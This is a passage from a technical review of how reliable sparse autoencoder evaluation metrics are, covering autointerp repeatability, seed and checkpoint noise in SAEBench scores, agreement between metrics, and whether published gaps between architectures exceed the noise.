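To find out, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four corpora (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code), five random draws of ten passages from each latent's top 100, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each description. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

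$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of one latent. The ICC is 1 if every latent gets the same score each time, and near 0 if a latent's score does not help predict its next score. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. By the usual convention, an ICC under 0.5 is poor.

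| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw of passages | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
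| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a latent's description has little effect on its score, except in fuzzing, but changing the passages makes the score almost unrepeatable on every metric. One latent in Pythia received nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The descriptions were too similar to explain this range, so the test passages probably caused it.

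A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent may respond to different things in code and in web text. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text, so specialised latents can't fully explain the disagreement.

Many researchers only want the best-described latents, for instance to steer a model with them. For this purpose the useful measure is top-k overlap, which compares the $k$ highest-scoring latents under two conditions. If the two lists are $A$ and $B$, their Jaccard overlap is

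$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten, from 250 latents, share three, they contain 17 different latents in total, so $J$ is 3/17, or 0.18. Two random lists would have a $J$ of about 0.02, so the "lift" over chance is about 8.6. Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, which is no better than chance. For detection it was 2.1 and 1.0. The coarse detection scale may contribute to the low lift, since many latents tie. Across paraphrases, the lift for detection was above 40 on both models, so about nine of the ten latents stayed the same.

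### When all the latents move together

If each latent's score went up or down independently, the average would barely change. For detection this is roughly what happened, but for simulation it was not. These are the average scores in the five draws:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
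| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

Chance variation that was independent across Pythia's 239 latents would typically move the simulation average by about 0.02, not by several tenths. The two models have no latents in common, yet their simulation averages rise and fall together, so something about each draw must have affected all the latents at once. Perhaps each draw used a single random seed and so took the same positions from every latent's ranked list of 100 passages. The paper doesn't discuss the pattern. This shared shift helps explain the negative ICCs, because this form of the ICC counts a shift common to all latents as disagreement within each one. By a rough calculation from the published means and spreads, removing the shift would raise Pythia's ICC from −0.02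 to about 0.12, which is still poor.

Passage length can also shift the scores of most latents in the same direction. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ran the simulation test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between preset answers. Scores averaged 0.084 higher on 17-token passages than on 64-token passages cut around the same words, and 40 of the 43 latents scored higher on the shorter passages.

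The choice of explainer had little effect on average scores when the two explainers were similar. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini changed average detection by only 0.006 on each model. A weaker explainer may matter more. In Chen's simulation test on passages from a public website, descriptions by GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 higher than those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so they did not measure its effect, but earlier work they review found lower detection and fuzzing scores with smaller judges.

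An average over $n$ latents therefore has two kinds of error. If $\sigma_{\text{latent}}$ is the independent noise in one latent's score and $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ is the typical size of a shift that affects all of them, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{latent}}}{n}$$

The following numbers are illustrative. They assume independent noise of 0.10 per latent and a shared shift of 0.02.

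| Latents | Independent part | Shared part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When scores are averaged over latents, the independent part of their variation shrinks as one over the square root of the number of latents, while the shared part doesn't shrink. This is how scores for single latents can be almost unrepeatable while Chanin's average over 1,000 latents varied by only about 0.5%. All of Chanin's runs used the same corpus, explainer and judge, so that figure could not include shifts from those choices.

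### Sampling the same latents again

To separate the effect of sampling latents from that of the language models, Chanin also scored one fixed set of 1,000 latents five times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, first with new random latents each time and then with the fixed set:

| SAE | Random latents | Fixed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65k | 0.839 ± 0.004 | 0.846 ± 0.002 |
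| Gemma 2 2B, 16k | 0.820 ± 0.003 | 0.829 ± 0.003 |
| GPT-2, 32k | 0.868 ± 0.003 | 0.867 ± 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32k | 0.860 ± 0.004 | 0.858 ± 0.003 |

Holding the latents fixed halved the noise on the wider Gemma SAE but made less difference on the others, so much of the remaining noise comes from the language models' own variation. Five runs are too few to determine exactly how much each source contributes.

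A fixed set can also make scores look more precise than they are. On the narrower Gemma SAE, the fixed latents scored 0.009 higher than the random ones, three times the standard deviation of either. The fixed latents may have been easier to describe, in which case scoring them again would repeat the error. Researchers also can't reuse the same latent indices on another SAE, since the order of latents is arbitrary.

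Using fewer latents increases noise about as much as expected. With 200 random latents instead of 1,000, the standard deviation on the narrower Gemma SAE was 0.010. The square-root rule predicts about 0.007, but the 0.010 comes from only three runs, so a difference this small is unremarkable.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly claim that pipeline choices together cause more variance than architecture, on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to architecture. For detection on Apertus, they attribute 50% to the corpus and 11% to architecture. A table in their appendix instead gives 50% and 2% for simulation, and 46% and 15% for detection.

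Latents have no counterparts across architectures, so architecture can contribute to these percentages only through differences between average scores. The pipeline's share also seems to include variation in the scores of single latents, most of which would cancel in an average. The published means, spreads and ICCs support this reading. For simulation on Pythia, the shares calculated this way are about 46% for the draw, 41% for the corpus and 2% for architecture, close to the appendix's 50%, 38% and 2%. The claim is well supported for the score of one latent, but the percentages don't show that the pipeline outweighs architecture in an average over hundreds of latents.

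The effect sizes between architectures have a similar problem. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores among latents:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The largest $d$ on Pythia was −0.44, for Matryoshka against a standard ReLU SAE on simulation. The same pair had a $d$ of 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity. $d$ reflects how much the two groups of latents overlap, and −0.44 is small to medium by convention. How certain the difference is also depends on the number of latents. With about 250 per SAE, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.09, so −0.44 is nearly five standard errors from zero. The difference is probably real for these two SAEs in this set-up, but with one training run per design, it may reflect the seed rather than the architecture.

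The Apertus results are a stronger reason for caution. The BatchTopK SAE scored 0.700 on detection and the Matryoshka SAE 0.619, a $d$ of about 0.7, though the paper describes all the effects on Apertus as small. But the same BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, apparently with the same corpus, explainer and judge, so its two scores differed by as much as the scores of the two architectures. The experiments may have included different kinds of latents. In the corpus experiment, for example, only about half of the Apertus latents had ten activating passages.

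These results seriously weaken comparisons between papers that use different pipelines. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that SAE A scores 0.82 on web text and B scores 0.84, and that both score 0.03 lower on code. If one paper tests A on web text and another tests B on code, A appears better, with 0.82 against 0.81. A paper that tests both on the same corpus will find B ahead by 0.02, whichever corpus it uses. Comparisons of averages within one pipeline are therefore much more reliable, if they include enough latents.

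Comparisons between architectures are not completely reliable, because a corpus could suit one architecture better than another. The experiments can't show how often this happens, since van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, draw, explainer and wording only for BatchTopK SAEs.

### High scores without reading the description

A score can also be repeatable because the way test items are built leaves clues that allow a high score without the description. Chen looked for such clues. A clue present in every run adds no variance, so measures such as the ICC can't detect it.

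The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents. In passages that activate the latent, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In each of the other passages, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average activating passage, rounded up. The other passages therefore usually have more marks. On a GPT-2 SAE, they averaged 3.6 marks, while activating passages averaged 1.9.

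A rule can exploit this by answering "no" whenever a passage has the number of marks used for non-activating passages. Over 1,001 stored test runs for 500 latents, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language-model judges, which did read the descriptions, reached 83.8%. The rule has to know that number of marks in advance, but a version that infers it from the unlabelled passages reached 90.2% on 500 new latents, compared with 84.4% for the judges. The evidence for this version was inconclusive on Gemma. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code.

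SAEBench's autointerp doesn't have this clue, because it shows the judge passages without marks.

Judges don't necessarily use a clue that the data contains. Chen rebuilt the items so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only −0.001. Chen also retested a published comparison of two Gemma Scope SAEs, in which the wider one led by 0.03 on fuzzing. Removing the clue changed that lead by only 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.015.

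Judges can also do well by reading the description. On passages without the position clue, where the latent's peak could fall anywhere, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it read the right description, and 0.01 when it read another latent's.

Chen tested rankings directly, using the simulation scores of 49 latents. Neuronpedia's stored passages usually place the strongest activation in the middle, so position is another clue that can be used without a description. The latents' ranking on these passages had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on passages without this clue, and the test did not show that the clue had distorted the order. But the test was weak, because it did not detect the distortion in any of 200 trials in which Chen deliberately added a position clue to half of a set of 43 latents.

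## Do the gaps between architectures exceed the noise?

Several gaps in benchmark scores between very different designs are clearly larger than the noise, but most gaps between close variants of one design are not. The main evidence comes from two sets of SAEs that Chanin trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin gave every SAE 32,768 latents and scored it on the SAEBench metrics at many points during training. Only the second set includes repeated runs, because one run in the first took about 12 hours on an H100.

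### Four very different SAEs

The first set has one BatchTopK SAE and one Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as the SAEs in the SAEBench collection.

Chanin calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for every metric. The signal is how far apart the four SAEs are. To measure it, take each SAE's average score $\bar{x}_v$ over all checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens, then the standard deviation of the four averages. The noise is how much one SAE's score wobbles between checkpoints. Most scores drift as training goes on, so the calculation first fits a smooth curve to each SAE's scores and keeps only the distances from the curve, $r_{v,t}$:

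$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{SD}_v(\bar{x}_v)}{\text{SD}(r_{v,t})}$$

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error and explained variance | 14.2 |
| Next-token loss | 8.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents zeroed | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 to 500 latents zeroed | 1.5 |
| RAVEL cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 |

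If the wobble is the only noise, choosing a winner from one checkpoint is more reliable than Chanin suggests in calling it roughly a coin flip for metrics with a ratio of 2 or less. When two SAEs are a typical distance apart for this set and errors are normally distributed, comparing one checkpoint of each ranks them correctly about 84% of the time at a ratio of 1, and about 96% at autointerp's ratio of 1.8. Accuracy is lower for pairs that are closer together and for picking the best of four.

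But each SAE has only one seed, so if a lucky start raised a run's score at every checkpoint, the increase would count as signal rather than noise. If all four designs were equally good, but luck gave the runs a standard deviation of 0.03 and each run wobbled by 0.01 between checkpoints, the ratio would still be about 3.

The ratios also mix the effects of architecture and sparsity. An SAE with 100 active latents normally reconstructs better than one of the same design with 50, so part of the 14.2 ratio comes from the difference in $k$. A high ratio shows that a metric separates these four SAEs, but not necessarily that it separates BatchTopK from Matryoshka.

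### Four close variants

The second set is closer to the choices researchers make when they tune a design. It consists of Matryoshka SAEs with $k = 100$ that differ only in how many inner dictionary sizes each training step draws at random ($n = 1$, 2, 3 or 4). Chanin trained each variant on 300 million tokens with three seeds and kept nine checkpoints from each of the 12 runs after a warm-up, so every metric has $4 \times 3 \times 9 = 108$ scores.

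Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant $v$ with seed $s$ at checkpoint $t$. Write $\bar{x}_{v,s}$ for the average of one run over its nine checkpoints, and $\bar{x}_v$ for the average of a variant over its three runs. The variation has three components:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname{Var}_v(\bar{x}_v)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v} \operatorname{Var}_s(\bar{x}_{v,s})$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{v,s} \operatorname{Var}_t(x_{v,s,t})$$

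The first is the variance between the four variants' overall averages. The second is the variance between runs of one variant, which is the training noise that the first set could not measure. The third is the variance within a single run. The between-variant share is the part of the total that depends on which variant a researcher trained:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

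Four identical variants would still have a nonzero share, because averages of noisy scores always differ a little. To see how large a share luck can produce, Chanin replaced the 108 scores with random numbers 5,000 times. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of trials, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than 0.1%. A share above 0.20 therefore counts as reliable evidence of a difference between variants, and one from 0.10 to 0.20 as weak evidence.

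Seven of the 34 metrics cleared 0.20, twelve fell between 0.10 and 0.20, and fifteen were below 0.10. The 34 include each setting of a metric separately, so SCR and TPP supply seven each. This table shows some of them, with the number of different variants that came first across the three seeds and the average rank correlation between seeds:

| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | Different winners | Rank correlation |
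|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.67 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 3 | −0.20 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 3 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3 | −0.33 |
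| TPP, 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.87 |

Seven metrics passed, but three of them measure nearly the same thing: squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction. Chanin groups a fourth metric, the fraction of latents that are alive, with these three, although it does not measure reconstruction. It had the highest share, at 0.78. The remaining three metrics were sae-probes at $k = 1$, sae-probes at $k = 5$ and RAVEL disentangle.

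The simulated null also makes it too easy for some metrics to pass. It treats all 108 scores as independent, but a run that scores high at one checkpoint tends to score high at the next. For a metric that varies mainly because of differences between runs that persist across checkpoints, each variant's average is effectively an average of three scores rather than 27. If differences between seeds were the only source of variation, four identical variants would have an average share of about 0.25, which is above the bar.

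A fairer test uses the number of seeds. When variants are identical, luck gives their averages a variance of about $V_{\text{seed}}/3$, so the useful ratio is

$$F = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}/3}$$

For sae-probes at $k = 1$, this ratio is $0.27/0.027 = 10$. With four variants and three seeds each, a ratio that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. At $k = 5$ the ratio is about 8, with a probability near 1%. For RAVEL disentangle it is 2.9, which would occur by chance about one time in ten. RAVEL disentangle's rankings of the variants also differed considerably between seeds, with an average correlation of 0.20, so its place among the seven is doubtful. Autointerp did not meet the threshold of 0.20, but its ratio is 4.4, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 34 metrics, one or two would reach that level by chance.

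The seed shares from the second set of SAEs also help estimate how much of the signal-to-noise ratios in the first set could come from seeds alone. For SCR with 20 latents zeroed, the seed share in the second set was 0.68 and the checkpoint share 0.17, so the variance between runs was four times the variance within them. If the same proportion held in the first set, seed differences alone would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2, more than half of the ratio that Chanin found. For sae-probes at $k = 1$, they would add only about 0.35, and for reconstruction error almost nothing. The high ratios for reconstruction and sae-probes therefore probably reflect real differences between the four SAEs, while the ratio for SCR is weaker evidence of such differences. The comparison is rough because the runs in the first set were five times as long.

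### Does the same variant win every time?

On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. These include SCR and TPP with ten latents zeroed, and sparse probing at $k = 1$. On these metrics, someone who trained each variant once and picked the best would have made a different choice with each seed.

This sounds damning, but luck alone would produce more such cases. Suppose that the variants are equally good, so each of the four has the same chance of coming first with any seed. The first seed can have any winner. The second then has a different one with probability 3/4, and the third differs from both with probability 2/4:

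$$P(\text{three winners}) = 1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.375$$

For all three seeds to have the same winner, the second and third must both match the first:

$$P(\text{one winner}) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.0625$$

Exactly two different winners account for the remaining 0.5625. Multiplying by 34 gives the number of metrics we would expect in each group:

| Different winners in three seeds | Probability by luck | Expected | Observed |
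|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0625 | 2.1 | 9 |
| Two | 0.5625 | 19.1 | 16 |
| Three | 0.375 | 12.8 | 9 |

The nine metrics with three winners are therefore consistent with chance, as Chanin also says. More surprisingly, nine metrics had the same winner every time (top row), when chance alone would produce only about two.

Most of that excess comes from the six "core" metrics, which cover reconstruction, living latents and the language model's predictions. If winners were random, we would expect 1.75 of the other 28 metrics to have a single winner, 15.75 to have two and 10.5 to have three. The observed counts are three or four, 15 or 16, and nine; the first two are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree about one metric. Winners were almost random among the metrics meant to capture the quality of latents.

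The full rankings contain more information than the winners alone. The four variants ranked in the same order on explained variance with every seed, which would happen by chance once in 576 times. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.67 for both sae-probes and autointerp, which random orders would match or exceed about 5% of the time. A negative average means little, because more than half of all random sets of three rankings have one.

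The best variant differs even between the steadier metrics. Reconstruction was always best with $n = 1$, while sae-probes at $k = 5$ was always highest with $n = 2$. More seeds would not remove this difference, so a researcher would have to decide which of the two properties matters more.

Consistency alone does not show that a metric measures SAE quality. TPP with 500 latents zeroed gives repeatable rankings, but it probably measures something else. The same variant won with all three seeds, and the average rank correlation was 0.87, higher than for sae-probes. But the score falls during training. In the first set of SAEs, each SAE's score fell by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens, while reconstruction, sae-probes and autointerp all improved. In the second set, the variant that won with every seed was the one whose score had fallen least. The decline also explains why the between-variant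 share of variance is only 0.05. The score changes so much during training that almost all the variance lies within runs.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

If one SAE were better than another in most respects, different metrics should rank them in the same order. In the first set, the average Spearman correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44, across the 30 metrics whose signal at least equalled their noise. In the second set it was 0.08 across 17 metrics, close to no agreement. Sparse probing at $k = 1$ and sparse probing at $k = 10$ had a correlation of −0.4.

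The 0.44 is probably a little too high, since many of the 30 are the same metric at a different setting. Chanin calculated the 0.08 using only seed 0, not the other two seeds. Each average is over only four SAEs.

A low correlation can mean that two metrics measure different things or that both are noisy. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the fractions of each score's variance that are not noise, the usual formula is

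$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

When half the variance in each metric's scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 between two metrics appears as 0.45. In the second set, differences between variants account for so little of the variance that even two metrics measuring exactly the same property could appear almost unrelated.

Agreement was also limited in a larger collection of SAEs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. They compared each SAE's autointerp score with how well its latents could steer the language model's output towards a chosen concept. Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of SAE pairs in the same order on both scores minus the fraction in opposite orders, was 0.30, so about 65% of pairs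 had the same order. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, $\tau$ averaged only 0.17 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.36). Some of the disagreement may be noise, since they had one run per combination and tested steering with 100 latents per SAE. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect the architecture with the best autointerp score to also be the best for steering.

### Which published gaps are large enough?

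Few papers that rank architectures repeat their training runs, so a reader has to borrow estimates of the noise from elsewhere. For some claims these are good enough to reach a verdict:

| Source | Gap | Runs per setting | Larger than the known noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Hierarchical designs lead by 30–40% on SCR | 1 | Yes for scoring noise, probably for training noise |
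| Bussmann and colleagues | Absorption of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK | 1 | Almost certainly |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Explained variance of 70% for Matryoshka and 72% for BatchTopK | 1 | Yes |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Latent activations 13.3% more consistent across seeds than with the best rival | 3 | Yes |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Decoder vectors 1.9% more consistent than with the best rival | 3 | Uncertain |

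Karvonen and colleagues zero 20 latents in their main SCR results. At that setting, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents had a mean score of 0.263 and a standard deviation of 0.008 when Chanin rescored it, which gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.03. If the margins of 30–40% are relative, a 30% lead over such a score would be about 0.08, which is too large for scoring noise to explain. Training noise could make a single comparison unreliable if its standard deviation were above about 0.028. Nobody has published that standard deviation, but seeds affect SCR more than they affect most metrics.

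As a different safeguard, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several sparsity levels, so that a real improvement shows up repeatedly. Their Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR across most of the usual range of L0. This is much better evidence than a comparison of one pair of SAEs, because a lucky run at one level does not help the others. It is still weaker than repeating the runs with new seeds, because all the SAEs shared one data order, which could have favoured Matryoshka at every level.

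Other experiments make this explanation unlikely. Matryoshka also led clearly on SCR in Ghosh and colleagues' longer runs on Qwen3-8B. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained five designs on synthetic activations with known true features, using five seeds at each sparsity level. Matryoshka recovered these features best but reconstructed the activations poorly, the same trade-off that SAEBench had found on Gemma. Matching Pursuit, another of the five designs, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

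Matryoshka's lead on SCR is thus very probably real on Gemma, but Karvonen and colleagues did not find it on Pythia-160M. They suggest that such a small model may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test.

The size of the lead also depends on when training stops. In the first set of SAEs at $k = 50$, BatchTopK's SCR score with 20 latents zeroed fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, while Matryoshka's rose by 0.008. At these rates, another billion tokens would widen the gap by about 0.07, nearly as much as the lead calculated above. Chanin takes the falling scores as a sign that SCR is faulty. But BatchTopK latents may really become worse at isolating a concept, since Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption in ReLU SAEs also got worse with more training data.

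The largest gap in the table is in absorption, and it comes from the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured how often latents that fire on words with a particular first letter failed to fire because a more specific latent had taken over. At an L0 of 40, the rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK also spread each letter over three latents on average, while Matryoshka used one. Each design had one run per sparsity level, with the same data order and hyperparameters.

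Chanin did not measure the noise in absorption scores, because absorption tests for one specific fault. The closest comparison is the effect of training data. Ghosh and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in data changed absorption in ReLU SAEs by 0.098 on average, less than a quarter of the 0.44 gap. Changing the seed would have to shift scores by far more than that to reverse the ranking.

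There is also a reason to expect the gap in every run. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary sparsity rules reward absorption. If an activation combines a general feature with strength 3 and a specific feature at right angles to it with strength 4, two separate latents use two places in a TopK budget and have an L1 penalty of $3 + 4 = 7$. One latent in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with one place and a penalty of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. An SAE is therefore sparser by either measure if the general latent stays inactive on such activations. The Matryoshka loss works against this because the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation without the more specific ones. From this argument we can predict the direction of the gap but not its size.

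**Reconstruction.** The difference of two percentage points in explained variance is small compared with the gap in absorption, but it also exceeds the noise. Among the close variants, seeds accounted for less than 1% of the variance in this metric and did not change the order of any two. The nested reconstructions in the Matryoshka loss are also likely to reduce accuracy somewhat.

**Probing with repeated runs.** *Beyond SAEs* has the most direct measurement of training noise for very different designs. It gives sae-probes scores for seven designs, each trained with three seeds, at an L0 of about 128. The scores here are AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one:

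| Design | Pythia-160M, k = 1 | Pythia-160M, k = 5 | GPT-2, k = 1 | GPT-2, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Every standard deviation across seeds rounds to 0.00, so none is above 0.005. A gap of more than about 0.011 between averages of three runs is therefore larger than the noise. MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, is clearly the worst of these designs at probing, and ReLU is clearly behind BatchTopK on Pythia at $k = 1$. The scores are too coarsely rounded to tell whether the 0.01 gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka exceeds the noise, but Matryoshka shows no sign of the probing lead it had on Gemma. A reliable ranking of designs on one language model can therefore fail to hold on another.

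*Beyond SAEs* mainly claims that its new method, ConSDL, improves consistency. ConSDL replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. The abstract reports gains of 17.6% in the consistency of decoder vectors and 35.9% in that of latent activations, but these are relative to the average of six other designs, some of them weak. Against the best rival on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%. The 13.3% gain is about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the standard deviations in the paper's more detailed tests round to 0.00, so this gain is well outside the noise. The 1.9% gain is about 0.016, averaged over 36 combinations of model, width and sparsity. That average difference may be real, but it is a poor guide to which method would do better in any one combination.

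*Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher SCR scores than a standard baseline at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. The consistency across levels counts in its favour, but a higher SCR score would not settle which SAE is better even if it were free of noise. SAEBench found SCR less informative on this model. When Chanin tested SCR on synthetic data, with ten latents zeroed, it ranked a perfect dictionary made from the true features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

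A metric with a bad reputation can still be worth using. *AbsTopK* (2025) omits autointerp because other researchers have questioned its reliability, but autointerp ranked the four close variants as consistently across seeds as the best settings of sae-probes did, and much more consistently than SCR.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adapts the language model to the SAE, reports sparse probing scores of 0.760 and 0.732 for its two conditions at $k = 1$. A gap of this size, 0.028, often decides a comparison. It is below the minimum reliable difference of 0.035 for the wider Gemma Scope SAE but above the minimum of about 0.016 for the narrower one. At $k = 2$ the scores are 0.833 and 0.832, and at $k = 5$ they are equal, so any advantage in this test disappears once the probe can use a second latent.

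## Do rankings survive a change of sparsity level or benchmark settings?

A design that ranks first with every seed can still rank lower when a setting changes. Changing a dictionary setting, such as L0, width, learning rate or training length, produces a different SAE. Changing $k$ or width also changes the overlap between seeds. Changing a metric setting, such as how many latents a probe may use, how many the benchmark zeroes, or the batch size and penalty for training the probe, changes what the score measures but not the SAE.

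### Different winners at different sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 from 20 to 1,000, and the ranking of the designs changed with L0. Below an L0 of 100, the seven designs differed clearly in loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, TopK second, Matryoshka fifth and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal. Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics at an L0 of 40 to 200, but often lost its lead above 200. ReLU, one of the weaker designs overall, had the best scores on sparse probing with one latent, but only in wide dictionaries with an L0 above 200.

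Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, explain how a low L0 can reward the wrong dictionary. Suppose two features point at right angles, each with strength 1, and the SAE can activate only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has no error when feature 1 occurs alone. When both occur, it misses feature 2 and has a squared error of 1. Now tilt the latent towards feature 2 by a small angle $\theta$. The errors become

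$$\text{feature 1 alone: } \sin^2\theta \approx \theta^2$$

$$\text{both features: } 1 - \sin 2\theta \approx 1 - 2\theta$$

With $\theta = 0.1$, the error rises by 0.01 in the first case and falls by 0.20 in the second. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error if the features ever occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not a local optimum, so training moves away from it regardless of the seed.

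They also simulated 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88. Ranking by reconstruction at this L0 would therefore place the trained SAE above the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the true features, so the two would be practically tied.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no bend at any L0, and treats this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct. But if SAEs reconstruct better by mixing features whenever L0 is too low, the mixing could hide a bend. The simulations don't show whether a single correct decomposition exists either, because they assume that the activations are sums of fixed directions.

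Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK's sparse probing scores peaked at an L0 of about 200 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. At another layer of Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored about the same at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0, so whether the two designs perform equally well depends on the L0 at which they are compared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU does better at high L0 because it can set a separate threshold for every latent.

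Giving both designs the same L0 doesn't necessarily show each at its best. To look for the best L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between the decoder vectors of one SAE,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

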